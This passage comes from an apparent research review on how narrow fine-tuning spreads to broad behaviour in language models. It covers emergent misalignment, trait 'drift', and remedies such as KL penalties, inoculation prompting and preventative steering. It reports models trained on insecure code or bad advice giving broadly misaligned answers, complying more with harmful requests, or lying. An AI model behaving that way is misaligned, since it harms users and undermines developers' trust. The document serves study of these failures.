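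The researchers first compared how efficient the two solutions were. Training adjusts a model to reduce the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the example answers. They scaled the changes each model had learned up and down and recorded the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and required smaller changes to the model.

To compare stability, they mixed random noise into the learned weights, *x*, replacing them with

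√(1 − ε²)*x* + ε*y*,

where *y* is noise at right angles to *x*, and ε sets the amount. At ε = 0 the weights stay the same, and at ε = 1 only noise remains. As ε rose, the narrow solution lost its fit to the training examples faster than the general one. The researchers also removed the penalty from the narrow models and continued training. The models returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

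Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a narrow solution without such a penalty by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the examples equally well but stayed better aligned on other questions.

It is surprising that general misalignment should fit medical examples better than a rule designed for them. In a discussion of the update, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow rule sometimes fails to recognise a medical question. The loss for an answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so a few very low probabilities can outweigh many good ones. Take these invented figures:

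- The general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.69.
- The narrow model gives 95 per cent of the bad answers a probability of 0.6, but misses the other 5 per cent and gives them 0.001. Its average loss is 0.83.

The narrow model gives the bad answers a higher probability on average, but training would still favour the general model. Another participant in the discussion objected that models easily recognise medical questions and could avoid the problem by treating doubtful ones as medical. The researchers had not yet tested their explanation.

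A third participant pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice while following a short instruction to be subtly harmful. Learning to follow that instruction everywhere may be simpler than learning when to follow it. This is close to inferring a character, since the model would be learning the outlook behind the examples. The preference for the general solution could therefore be weaker when many different people wrote the text.

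### The tokens around every chat

A preference may spread broadly without the model inferring a character. A chat model reads every conversation in a fixed template, in which special tokens mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The Piggyback Hypothesis, proposed in 2026, is that these tokens carry trained behaviour to new topics. Because they appear in every training example, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever it reads them, and they also appear in every later conversation, whatever the topic.

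The experiments on default personas offer some support. Zhao and colleagues replaced their trained models' activity at certain tokens with the original model's. Restoring the original activity at the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply tended to remove more of a habit that had spread widely, while restoring it at the system prompt mattered more for a habit that had stayed narrow.

The format of a question also matters. Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences that often included numbers such as 666, generated by a model that had been told to be evil. The trained models were most misaligned when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Models trained on insecure code likewise gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in Python code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the training answers could determine whether later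 training on good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. A change in a model's character should depend less on such details.

Framing tokens alone cannot easily explain the result of the classroom control in GPT-4o, because the harmless version of the training had the same tokens around its conversations. The hypothesis could still hold if the explicit request for insecure code gave the model something else to attach the behaviour to. But the tokens also don't explain why a model trained on answers containing flawed code went on to recommend murder.

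The two accounts may describe different parts of one process. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the default persona exerts its influence at the tokens that introduce the reply. Training could change the character represented there, and the template would then bring that character into every conversation.

### Admirers of a politician and of a stranger

The table below lists the predictions inferred from each account for a case where a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model to praise a well-known politician and another to praise an unknown engineer in similar words.

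| Account | Praise for the politician | Praise for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers a character | Its opinions move towards those of the politician's admirers | Its political opinions change little |
| Training favours the most efficient solution | A partisan character the model already knows may fit the praise better than a special rule | The model may learn a rule about her name, or a general habit of praise |
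| Framing tokens carry the behaviour | Praise or its tone appears on other topics | The same happens, because the tokens don't depend on fame |

If the model infers a character, repeated praise should strengthen the inference. Each example is a little more likely to come from a supporter than an opponent, so hundreds of them could make the model treat the speaker as almost certainly a supporter. This could be why the versions of GPT-4.1 trained on country music moved further to the right than one listener's taste would justify. Repeating praise for the engineer would not have this effect, because she has no political following.

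A broad change is more efficient than a narrow one only if the broad character helps the model predict the training answers. A partisan character might help with answers about the politician, because it would supply the arguments and phrases that supporters use. But the politician's name appears in every example, which makes a narrow rule unusually easy to learn. A rule that depends on a name should fail less often than one that has to recognise any medical question.

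Whether the praise is true may matter too. Praising the engineer for designs that really are good suggests only that the speaker knows her work, but claiming that she could outrun an Olympic champion suggests a flatterer, a liar or a comedian, whether or not anyone has heard of her. Marks, Lindsey and Olah similarly predict that training a model to deny knowing instructions it must keep secret would make it more willing to lie in general. By the same reasoning, training a model to call Elon Musk fitter than LeBron James could make it less honest on unrelated subjects.

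## How closely does spread in models resemble the halo effect?

Training a model to flatter Musk could make it less honest in general if flattery and dishonesty go together in models. Psychologists have measured how closely many such traits go together in people. If models learned the same links from human writing, those measurements should predict which other traits change when training strengthens one.

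Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this on 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, power-seeking and a tendency to claim to be sentient. For each trait, they prepared questions that give a model a chance to show it, and had GPT-5.6 Luna score the answers from 0 to 100. They replaced questions that also brought out other traits. They then strengthened each trait in four ways:

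- a system prompt that told the model to show the trait
- eight sample answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 sample answers
- reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward.

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its version from before assistant training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suits every model, which limited the total to 240 runs. Hunter and colleagues dropped 24 runs in which the intended trait barely changed.

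They measure spread, which they call spillover, as the change in one trait after they strengthen another. They first stretch the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90 to 99 counts more than five times as much as a rise from 50 to 59. They then divide the change by the standard deviation of that trait's scores. A spillover of +0.5 from cooperation to narcissism would mean that strengthening cooperation raised narcissism by half a standard deviation.

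The other traits typically shifted by an average of about a quarter of the intended effect (a median ratio of 0.27). For example, a run that raised narcissism by 2 would shift the other traits by about 0.5 on average, up or down. Runs with larger intended effects also tended to have larger side effects.

### Predictions from human psychology

People who score high on narcissism tend to score low on honesty and humility, with a correlation of about −0.4. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a written summary of findings like this one, and it predicted a change for every pair of traits. They ranked the predicted changes and the actual changes after fine-tuning from most negative to most positive, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.32. The correlation was 0.71 when they instead predicted each model's changes from the same fine-tuning of the other two models. Squaring these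 correlations shows that the predictions from human psychology account for about a tenth of the variation in rank, and those from the other models for about half.

The human correlations predicted changes in narcissism and power-seeking fairly well, but not changes in self-preservation, which has no close human counterpart in the psychological data.

Both figures reflect more than resemblance. Opus estimated many of the human links, and its mistakes would lower the 0.32. But it did about as well, at 0.34 to 0.35, when it could use any approach, so the psychological theory gave it no clear advantage. The 0.71 may be high partly because all three models learned from the same sample answers. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that no answer expresses only one trait. Any unintended habit in the answers would reach all three models.

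The comparison is also about a model's own behaviour, while the halo effect is about judging someone else. The human data show which traits people report having together, so even a perfect match would not show that models misjudge people the way people do.

Some effects were the opposite of those predicted. In people, cooperation goes with kindness, but fine-tuning the models to cooperate lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. The same fine-tuning also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.84.

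### Drift

Cooperation may not fully explain those changes. Hunter and colleagues found that each model tends to change in characteristic ways no matter which trait they train, which they call drift. They measure drift in a trait by averaging its changes across all the runs that trained something else. Predicting this average for every run gave a correlation of 0.58 with the actual changes, well above the 0.32 from human psychology.

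They also fine-tuned copies of each model on answers designed to express no particular trait. The table shows three of the changes in Qwen3.5-9B.

| Trait | Change after neutral training | Average change after training other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Caring about the user | −0.34 | −0.99 |

Qwen's drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the assistant and its earlier version. Many kinds of fine-tuning may therefore undo some of the training that made the model a polite assistant. That would partly explain the cooperation result, since the drift includes both caring less about the user and complying with more harmful requests.

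Drift makes it easy to credit a preference with changes it did not cause. Suppose a developer trains Qwen3.5-9B to praise an engineer, and its care for the user falls by 1.0. A comparison with the original model would suggest that admiring the engineer had made it callous. But training on other traits lowers the same score by 0.99 on average. A fairer estimate is

effect of the preference = change after training on it − average change after training on comparable preferences.

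Here the engineer would account for a change of only −0.01. Neutral training would be a weaker control because it lowers the score by only 0.34, which would leave most of the drift in the estimate. The best comparison would be copies of the model trained on answers of the same length and tone that praise other people.

Drift could also explain much of the change that Terry's two sports-team models shared, but not the political split between the country and hip-hop versions of GPT-4.1.

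Other studies have found that models also change after training that involves no preference. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), fine-tuning a model on ordinary programming exercises increased its stereotype bias. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on material with no preferred animal. The probability that a model would name a given animal as its favourite still shifted, especially if it was high to begin with, though mostly much less than after training on material from a model with a favourite. Because training without a preference can also change a model, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on bad medical advice with a copy trained on the same amount of good advice, rather than with the original model.

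Measuring how far a model's internal activity has moved cannot replace such a control. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trained four models on dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama and Qwen models, training on the safe answers moved the activity about 70 per cent as far as training on the dangerous ones. But across the four models, less than 0.5 per cent of responses were misaligned after training on safe answers, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 per cent after training on dangerous ones.

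Drift can be small. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and tested it for narcissism and related traits. After small and medium amounts of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

### People and models compared

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the effect arise? | Often while judging, though repeated pairings can also change what someone likes | While answering, from names or examples in the prompt, or earlier, in training |
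| Which kinds of spread have experiments shown? | Across traits and by association | By association, with weaker evidence across a person's traits; after training on tastes, also to unrelated topics |
| Can the judge report the influence? | Usually not | Seldom, though some large models can report a trained preference |
| Is it equal in both directions? | No | Not after fine-tuning; more nearly so after reinforcement learning |
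| What reduces it? | Scoring one quality at a time; hiding the person's identity | Scoring one quality at a time; hiding the name or label |

Spread can arise from judging or from learning, and the difference between the two is less sharp than it looks. Hughes and Perugini (2023) consider the suggestion that the halo effect and learning from pairings, as in Walther's experiments with faces, belong to one class, in which a feature of one thing changes how people see another. In the experiment by Camuffo and colleagues, a line about a famous backer changed models' choice between businesses without any training. Hunter and colleagues found that the spread from a system prompt correlated with the spread from fine-tuning (0.58). Sample answers in the prompt predicted the effects of fine-tuning well in the early version of Qwen (0.67) but poorly in the finished assistant (0.16).

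Like Nisbett and Wilson's students, models often fail to report what influenced their judgments. *Value Leakage* found this for favouritism, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found it for decisions such as loan approvals.

Models can more easily report the preference itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose for 100 invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who cares about the noise and price of washing machines. The training examples showed the characters' choices but not their reasons. Partway through training, the choices of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights implied priorities that correlated at 0.82 with the ones the researchers had set, but the priorities it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those behind its choices. With three times as much training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The smaller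 Qwen models also learned to choose well, but not to describe their priorities accurately.

A model can report its preferences accurately without observing its own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which used a similar design, GPT-4o's stated priorities also matched its choices fairly well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training might have taught the model a fact about its preferences, which it then recalled.

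A model that can report its preference may still be unable to identify where that preference spreads. Hunter and colleagues asked models to predict how training on one of their traits would change another. The models predicted the direction correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 was correct 64 per cent of the time for the same models. The models therefore showed no advantage in predicting their own changes, although forecasting a change is a different task from noticing one that has already happened.

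In people, good impressions spread further than bad ones. Graef and Unkelbach (2016) found in *Halo Effects in Trait Assessment Depend on Information Valence* that learning that someone is honest makes them seem industrious, but learning that they lie does not make them seem lazy. *Inferential Costs of Trait Centrality in Impression Formation* notes a similar pattern in Asch's experiment with lists of adjectives. Participants' agreement about whether the person described was happy was 90 per cent when the list included "warm" but 66 per cent when it included "cold".

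Hunter and colleagues tested a different kind of symmetry, whether training trait A changes trait B as much as training B changes A. Fine-tuning models to be honest and humble lowered their narcissism by 0.59, but training them to be narcissistic left their honesty and humility almost unchanged. Across all pairs, the effect in one direction predicted the reverse effect poorly after fine-tuning (0.18) and much better after reinforcement learning (0.56). Nobody has compared how far a trained liking for a person spreads with how far a trained dislike of the same person does.

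In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score several qualities of student essays. He measured the halo effect as the correlation that remained between the scores after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. In six of the cheaper models, asking for each score in a separate request cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Lai and colleagues found a similar benefit when a different human rater scored each quality.

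Sunkavalli also compared models with trained people scoring the same essays on the same scales. On one set of essays, the models' median was 0.19 and the two human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the models' median was 0.37 and the human figures were 0.53 and 0.59. Models therefore seem no more prone to the halo effect than people are, but the measure is fragile. An earlier comparison, across different essays and scales, had suggested that models might be worse, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

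### Inherited from text, or produced in another way?

Models may resemble people because they learned from human writing which qualities go together. Or the resemblance may be partly a coincidence, with drift and other quirks of training producing changes that look like a halo effect.

Evidence for inheritance comes from how models represent people. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity for each of 385 traits, such as joyful versus miserable. They compared the similarities between these directions with the correlations between the same traits in volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The two patterns correlated at 0.77, or 0.71 with pairs of near-synonyms excluded. The model's two main dimensions were competence and warmth, which psychologists had already found in people's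 impressions of one another.

Their prompts named characters from those ratings, so the model could have drawn on what it had learned about them in training. Without the names, the match fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on the traits that could be compared, still far above chance. Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses this structure when it judges someone. The steering experiments by Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that it could, because shifting a word along one quality also changed the model's answers about overlapping qualities.

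Models also reproduce these links when they predict people's questionnaire answers, but they exaggerate them. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 816 people's answers to 20 personality questions and asked the models to predict the same people's answers on nine other questionnaires. The correlations in Gemini 2.5's predictions followed the human ones closely but were about 1.42 times as strong.

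That looks like a halo effect, but Liu and colleagues suggest that the models leave out the random error in human answers, which weakens correlations. If error made up 30 per cent of the variation in each human score, an unbiased model that reproduced the true correlations perfectly would show correlations 1.43 times (1 ÷ 0.7) as strong as those observed in people. Random error would not so easily explain a result in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), where models rated appealing profiles higher than people did and unappealing ones lower.

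Models also inherit only part of the human pattern of links between traits. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), the links in DeepSeek-V3.2's answers correlated at 0.43 with the human pattern, compared with 0.56 between groups of people. Llama-3.1-8B did not reproduce the pattern.

When models answer personality questionnaires about themselves, the resemblance often disappears. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews studies in which the trait groupings found in people fitted models' answers poorly. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with about 21,000 people on questions worded in opposite directions. People who agreed with one wording tended to reject the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), while models that gave high numbers to one wording tended to give them to its opposite as well (+0.61 to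 +0.81). A habit of choosing high or low numbers could make a model's ratings of a person agree with one another even if the model had no opinion of that person.

The results of Hunter and colleagues also limit how much inheritance can explain. If spread mainly followed links the model had learned from text, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should produce similar patterns of spread, but the two correlated at only 0.42. In an earlier version of their experiment, they measured how fine-tuning on each of 24 traits shifted a Qwen model's internal activity. About half the size of each shift came from a direction shared by all of them. After they removed this direction, the shifts for traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed than those for other pairs.

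Inheritance is therefore a better explanation for how a model judges other people than for how training changes its own behaviour. A model that favours an engineer and also rates her as kinder and cleverer may be using links between traits that it learned from human writing. If the model also becomes less careful with users, drift is at least as likely a cause, and we can't predict the direction of the change from the human halo effect.

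## What would keep the preference narrow?

Suppose a developer wants a model to favour an engineer, perhaps because she presents the developer's products, without changing the model's answers about anything else. The developer can change the training so that the preference spreads less, or check the finished model for spread before releasing it. A change to the training has to stop the spread while keeping the preference, since a model that never learned the preference would also show no spread.

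Researchers developed these remedies without testing them on a preference for a person. Most of the researchers studied emergent misalignment, where the narrow training is on bad medical advice or insecure code instead of a preference, and the spread appears as harmful answers on other subjects.

### Penalising changes on other subjects

The most direct remedy penalises the model during training whenever its answers on other subjects move away from the original model's. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer *i* a probability of *qᵢ* and the trained model gives it *pᵢ*, then

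*D* = the sum, over all answers, of *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* ÷ *qᵢ*).

Take the question of whether population decline brought down Rome. If the original model says yes half the time and the trained model says yes 80 per cent of the time, *D* is 0.8 ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.19. If the answers have not changed, *D* is zero. In practice, the calculation covers possible next tokens instead of whole answers. Training then minimises

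loss on the training examples + λ × average *D*,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Soligo and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to produce their narrow model. Since the misalignment returned without it, a developer would have to keep the penalty for as long as the model trains on the examples.

The penalty's effect depends on which texts it covers. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty calculated on the training examples themselves, which discourages the change the developer wants as well as unwanted ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut misaligned answers to general questions by about 90 per cent but also removed nearly half of the narrow behaviour.

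The same penalty stopped the model from learning an exercise in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings. Its accuracy stayed at 0 to 1 per cent, compared with 30 to 38 per cent after ordinary training. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where the model had a lot to learn but did not have to reverse anything it had already learned. Learning to prefer someone the original model disliked might be more like learning the swapped signs.

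Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, applied the penalty to neutral conversations instead. Across nine tasks it did worse overall than the three other established methods they tried, even though they chose the best of three strengths for each task. But their tasks required the model to carry one habit, such as answering in French, over to new subjects while leaving another behind, such as giving dangerous advice. A penalty on neutral text holds back both. Riché and colleagues argue that developers rarely want to limit everything a model learns, but a developer who wants a preference to stay with one person does, so the result from Soligo and colleagues is the better guide here.

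The penalty limits changes only on the kinds of text it covers. If the neutral conversations are about cooking and travel, the model's judgments about criminal justice could still change.

### Mixing in ordinary examples

Another remedy is to train on ordinary conversations alongside the narrow examples. Graham and colleagues retrained their right-leaning and left-leaning economics versions of GPT-4.1 with one ordinary example for every economics example. The left-leaning version kept about half of its shift on other topics and still changed significantly on all ten, while the right-leaning version changed significantly on only two. Ordinary assistant answers may lean slightly left, as GPT-4.1's do, and would then counteract a shift to the right more than a shift to the left.

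Spread that seems to have disappeared may only be harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

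Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations produced the same pattern. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with as much as 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer in a template that looked like code, the rate was 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent for a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations also looked aligned on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code.

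A model trained on a mix of ordinary conversations and praise for Elon Musk might discuss the fall of Rome normally, but lean towards his admirers' views when the question also mentions rockets or asks for a reply in the style of a post on X.

The choice of ordinary examples also makes a difference. Kaczér and colleagues looked for examples that a misaligned model handles badly. They trained several misaligned models on other subjects and scored each ordinary example by

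(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the original model) ÷ loss of the original model.

They added a small constant to the bottom of the fraction to stop very low losses from dominating the ranking. If the original model's loss on an example is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is 0.5. They mixed in the highest-scoring examples but left out refusals because they made the model's other answers less coherent. Adding only 5 per cent of such examples cut misaligned answers to general questions by 94 per cent on average and left the narrow behaviour intact.

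To use this method for the engineer, a developer would first need models in which a similar preference had already spread. The developer could create them by training models to prefer other people, just as Kaczér and colleagues did not use the subject they were protecting. Results from Dubiński and colleagues are a reason to test the finished model with cues from its training as well as with standard questions.

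*TAME* (2026) proposes a finer change to the training data by tracing emergent misalignment to individual tokens in the training answers and masking those tokens. If the spread came mostly from partisan phrases in the praise for a politician, masking those phrases might leave the preference in place.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two teams independently proposed a stranger remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer includes in the training examples an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction after training.

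In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. A model trained on the same answers with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English but still often used capitals.

The method seems to work because the prompt already makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 normally and 0.5 when the prompt asks for Spanish. The loss, −ln *p*, is 4.6 without the prompt and 0.7 with it, so with the prompt there is much less loss to reduce by changing the model's default language. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt has to describe the behaviour. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code did not prevent misalignment from training on insecure code.

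They also tested the method on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, the kind of preferences that made GPT-4.1 misaligned in Woodruff's experiment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples substantially reduced the misalignment, and the model still expressed the unpopular tastes without that sentence in the prompt. This is the best evidence that a developer can keep a preference and reduce its wider effects.

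Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), the other team with a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested something close to a halo effect. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training examples, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambience scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 2 or lower. The model learned to treat ambience as a sign of a good review, and its accuracy fell on test reviews where the link was reversed.

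When the training prompt stated that reviews with the ambience category had higher scores, the model relied on ambience much less. The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. The same false hint about food or shoe size worked much worse. If a set of training ratings happened to favour one company's products, a developer could likewise state that bias in the training prompt.

Wichers and colleagues identify several weaknesses:

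- The developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance.
- Small changes in wording matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy in a mathematics task, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well.
- The benefit may shrink with longer training.
- Some models became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

They also found that prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, which gives a way to choose between prompts. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the test worked.

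Inoculation can also leave the behaviour attached to a cue. Dubiński and colleagues found that system prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, even when they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version of the insecure code, which had seemed safe in GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

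If the preference is for a politician, the prompt would have to describe the spread without mentioning the preference. A developer might add "You share all the opinions of a loyal party member" to the examples that praise the politician. Adding "You admire this politician" would be a mistake, because the model might then admire the politician only when prompted to.

### Countering a direction

Instead of using a prompt, the developer can push the model's internal activity towards the unwanted quality during training, along a direction such as evil versus helpful. This method is called preventative steering. If fitting the examples would require a shift of 2 along that direction, and the developer has already supplied a push of 2, training doesn't have to change the weights in that respect. The developer removes the push after training.

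Other methods block the direction. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the model's activity, *h*, with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* during training, where *v* is the unwanted direction, with length 1. This removes the part of the activity that lies along *v*. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that discourages increases in a fixed set of internal features during training. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent across six subject areas without making the model worse at the trained task. The misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

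Blocking would be risky if the preference for the engineer and its spread depended on the same direction. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the reckless-character directions also stopped his model from learning the narrow bad advice. Blocking a general direction for "good" might likewise remove a model's preference for the engineer.

Kaczér and colleagues tested several remedies under the same conditions. The table shows averages calculated from their results for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained once on each of four harmful datasets.

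| Remedy | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers on the training topic | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training examples | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
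| 5% ordinary examples, chosen by score | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

In this comparison, a developer who wanted to keep the narrow behaviour would do best with the selected ordinary examples. Preventative steering left slightly less misalignment but removed over a third of the narrow behaviour. The inoculation prompt was much more effective in the 32-billion-weight version of the model, but it also weakened the narrow behaviour there.

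Steering failed badly when used during reinforcement learning. Without steering, the training raised a small model's accuracy in school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent, but with strong steering towards "evil", accuracy fell to 38 per cent. An inoculation prompt did not cause a similar drop.

A remedy that acts on one direction can also affect unrelated behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on examples of hallucination (invented facts) while steering them towards hallucination to prevent them from learning it. They then tested the models with a standard set of harmful requests. The strongest steering cut the share of these requests that succeeded from 72 to 4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61 to 22 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet all three models still hallucinated in at least 70 per cent of cases. The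 steering changed how often the models refused requests far more than it changed how often they hallucinated.

That side effect happened to be good, and part of it probably came from undoing damage the hallucination examples had done to the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on one test, while unsafe answers on another test fell. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 points within each series of runs, so a developer who checked only the model's knowledge would have missed these side effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small differences are uncertain.

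Riché and colleagues replace the direction with an adapter. They first train a LoRA on the unwanted behaviour alone, using text on other subjects. They then freeze this adapter and attach it while a second one learns the main task. In the notation used earlier for LoRA, a layer computes with

*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂

during the main training, where only *B*₂ and *A*₂ change. The released model uses *W* + *B*₂*A*₂. Since the first adapter already supplies the unwanted behaviour, the second has less reason to learn it.

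On average across the nine tasks, these adapters offered better trade-offs between the wanted and unwanted behaviour than the earlier methods, though the margins of error were wide. They also worked where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted behaviour, for example because the model refused to produce hate speech. The simplest version left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting did. In the politician example, a developer could train the first adapter on partisan opinions that never mention the politician, then attach it while the model learned to praise them.

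### Why weaker training is not narrower training

Instead of using these methods, a developer might hope to limit the spread by training more gently, so that the model changes less. A lower learning rate makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and a lower LoRA rank allows fewer kinds of change.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained some copies to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others to agree sycophantically with users about law or medicine. They varied the training settings widely, including learning rates from 0.00000001 to 0.01. They then measured how often each copy showed the behaviour in-domain, on the topic it was trained on, and out-of-domain, on topics such as cooking, home repairs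 and finance.

The two rates turned out to follow a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 98 per cent about 2. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where a rate has little room to change. On the stretched scale, the results for each pair of topics lie close to a straight line. The slope, *β*, is how fast the behaviour grows on the other topic as it grows on the trained one. The intercept, *α*, is the other topic's position on the stretched scale when the rate on the trained topic is 50 per cent.

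For unsafe advice about medicine and home repairs, one line accounted for 97 per cent of the variation across all models and settings. It accounted for at least 90 per cent in each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison, which covered both kinds of behaviour.

Changing the training settings mostly moved a model along the line relating its unsafe advice about medicine to its unsafe advice about home repairs. A low learning rate reduced unsafe advice about home repairs only by reducing unsafe advice about medicine. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope varied by at most 0.13 between weight-decay settings, and the slopes for different LoRA ranks were within 0.13 of the slope for training every weight. One explanation is that the settings control how much the model changes, while the examples determine what kind of change it makes. If the easiest way to fit the examples is to give reckless advice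 in general, gentler training makes the model's advice slightly reckless on every topic.

The line is less reliable for models that the researchers did not use to fit it. When they left out one model at a time, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both kinds of behaviour. OLMo-3-7B, for example, had a slope of only 0.16 between extreme sports and medicine, while the other four had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. A developer could use the line for a rough forecast but would still have to test the model.

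### Training only the last layers

Changing which layers were trained did alter the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers and froze the rest. Between medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of topics for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

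This example uses these two slopes and an invented intercept of −0.5 for both lines. An in-domain rate of 90 per cent has a probit of 1.28. Training the first layers gives −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31, which converts back to 62 per cent. Training the last layers gives −0.5 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.03, or 49 per cent.

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, first layers | Out-of-domain rate, last layers |
|---|---|---|
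| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

Training the first layers more gently could lower the out-of-domain rate from 62 to 31 per cent, but the in-domain rate would fall from 90 to 50 per cent. Training the last layers instead would keep the in-domain rate at 90 per cent and lower the out-of-domain rate to 49 per cent.

In the top row, the last layers produce more spread, because a flatter line through the same point lies higher on the left. The real lines also have different intercepts, so a developer can't choose which layers to train from the slopes alone. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of training runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two points. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. Where both in-domain rates were at least 50 per cent, the median reduction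 was 28 points, and training the last layers gave the lower out-of-domain rate in 94 per cent of comparisons. Training the last layers therefore helps most when the model has learned the behaviour well.

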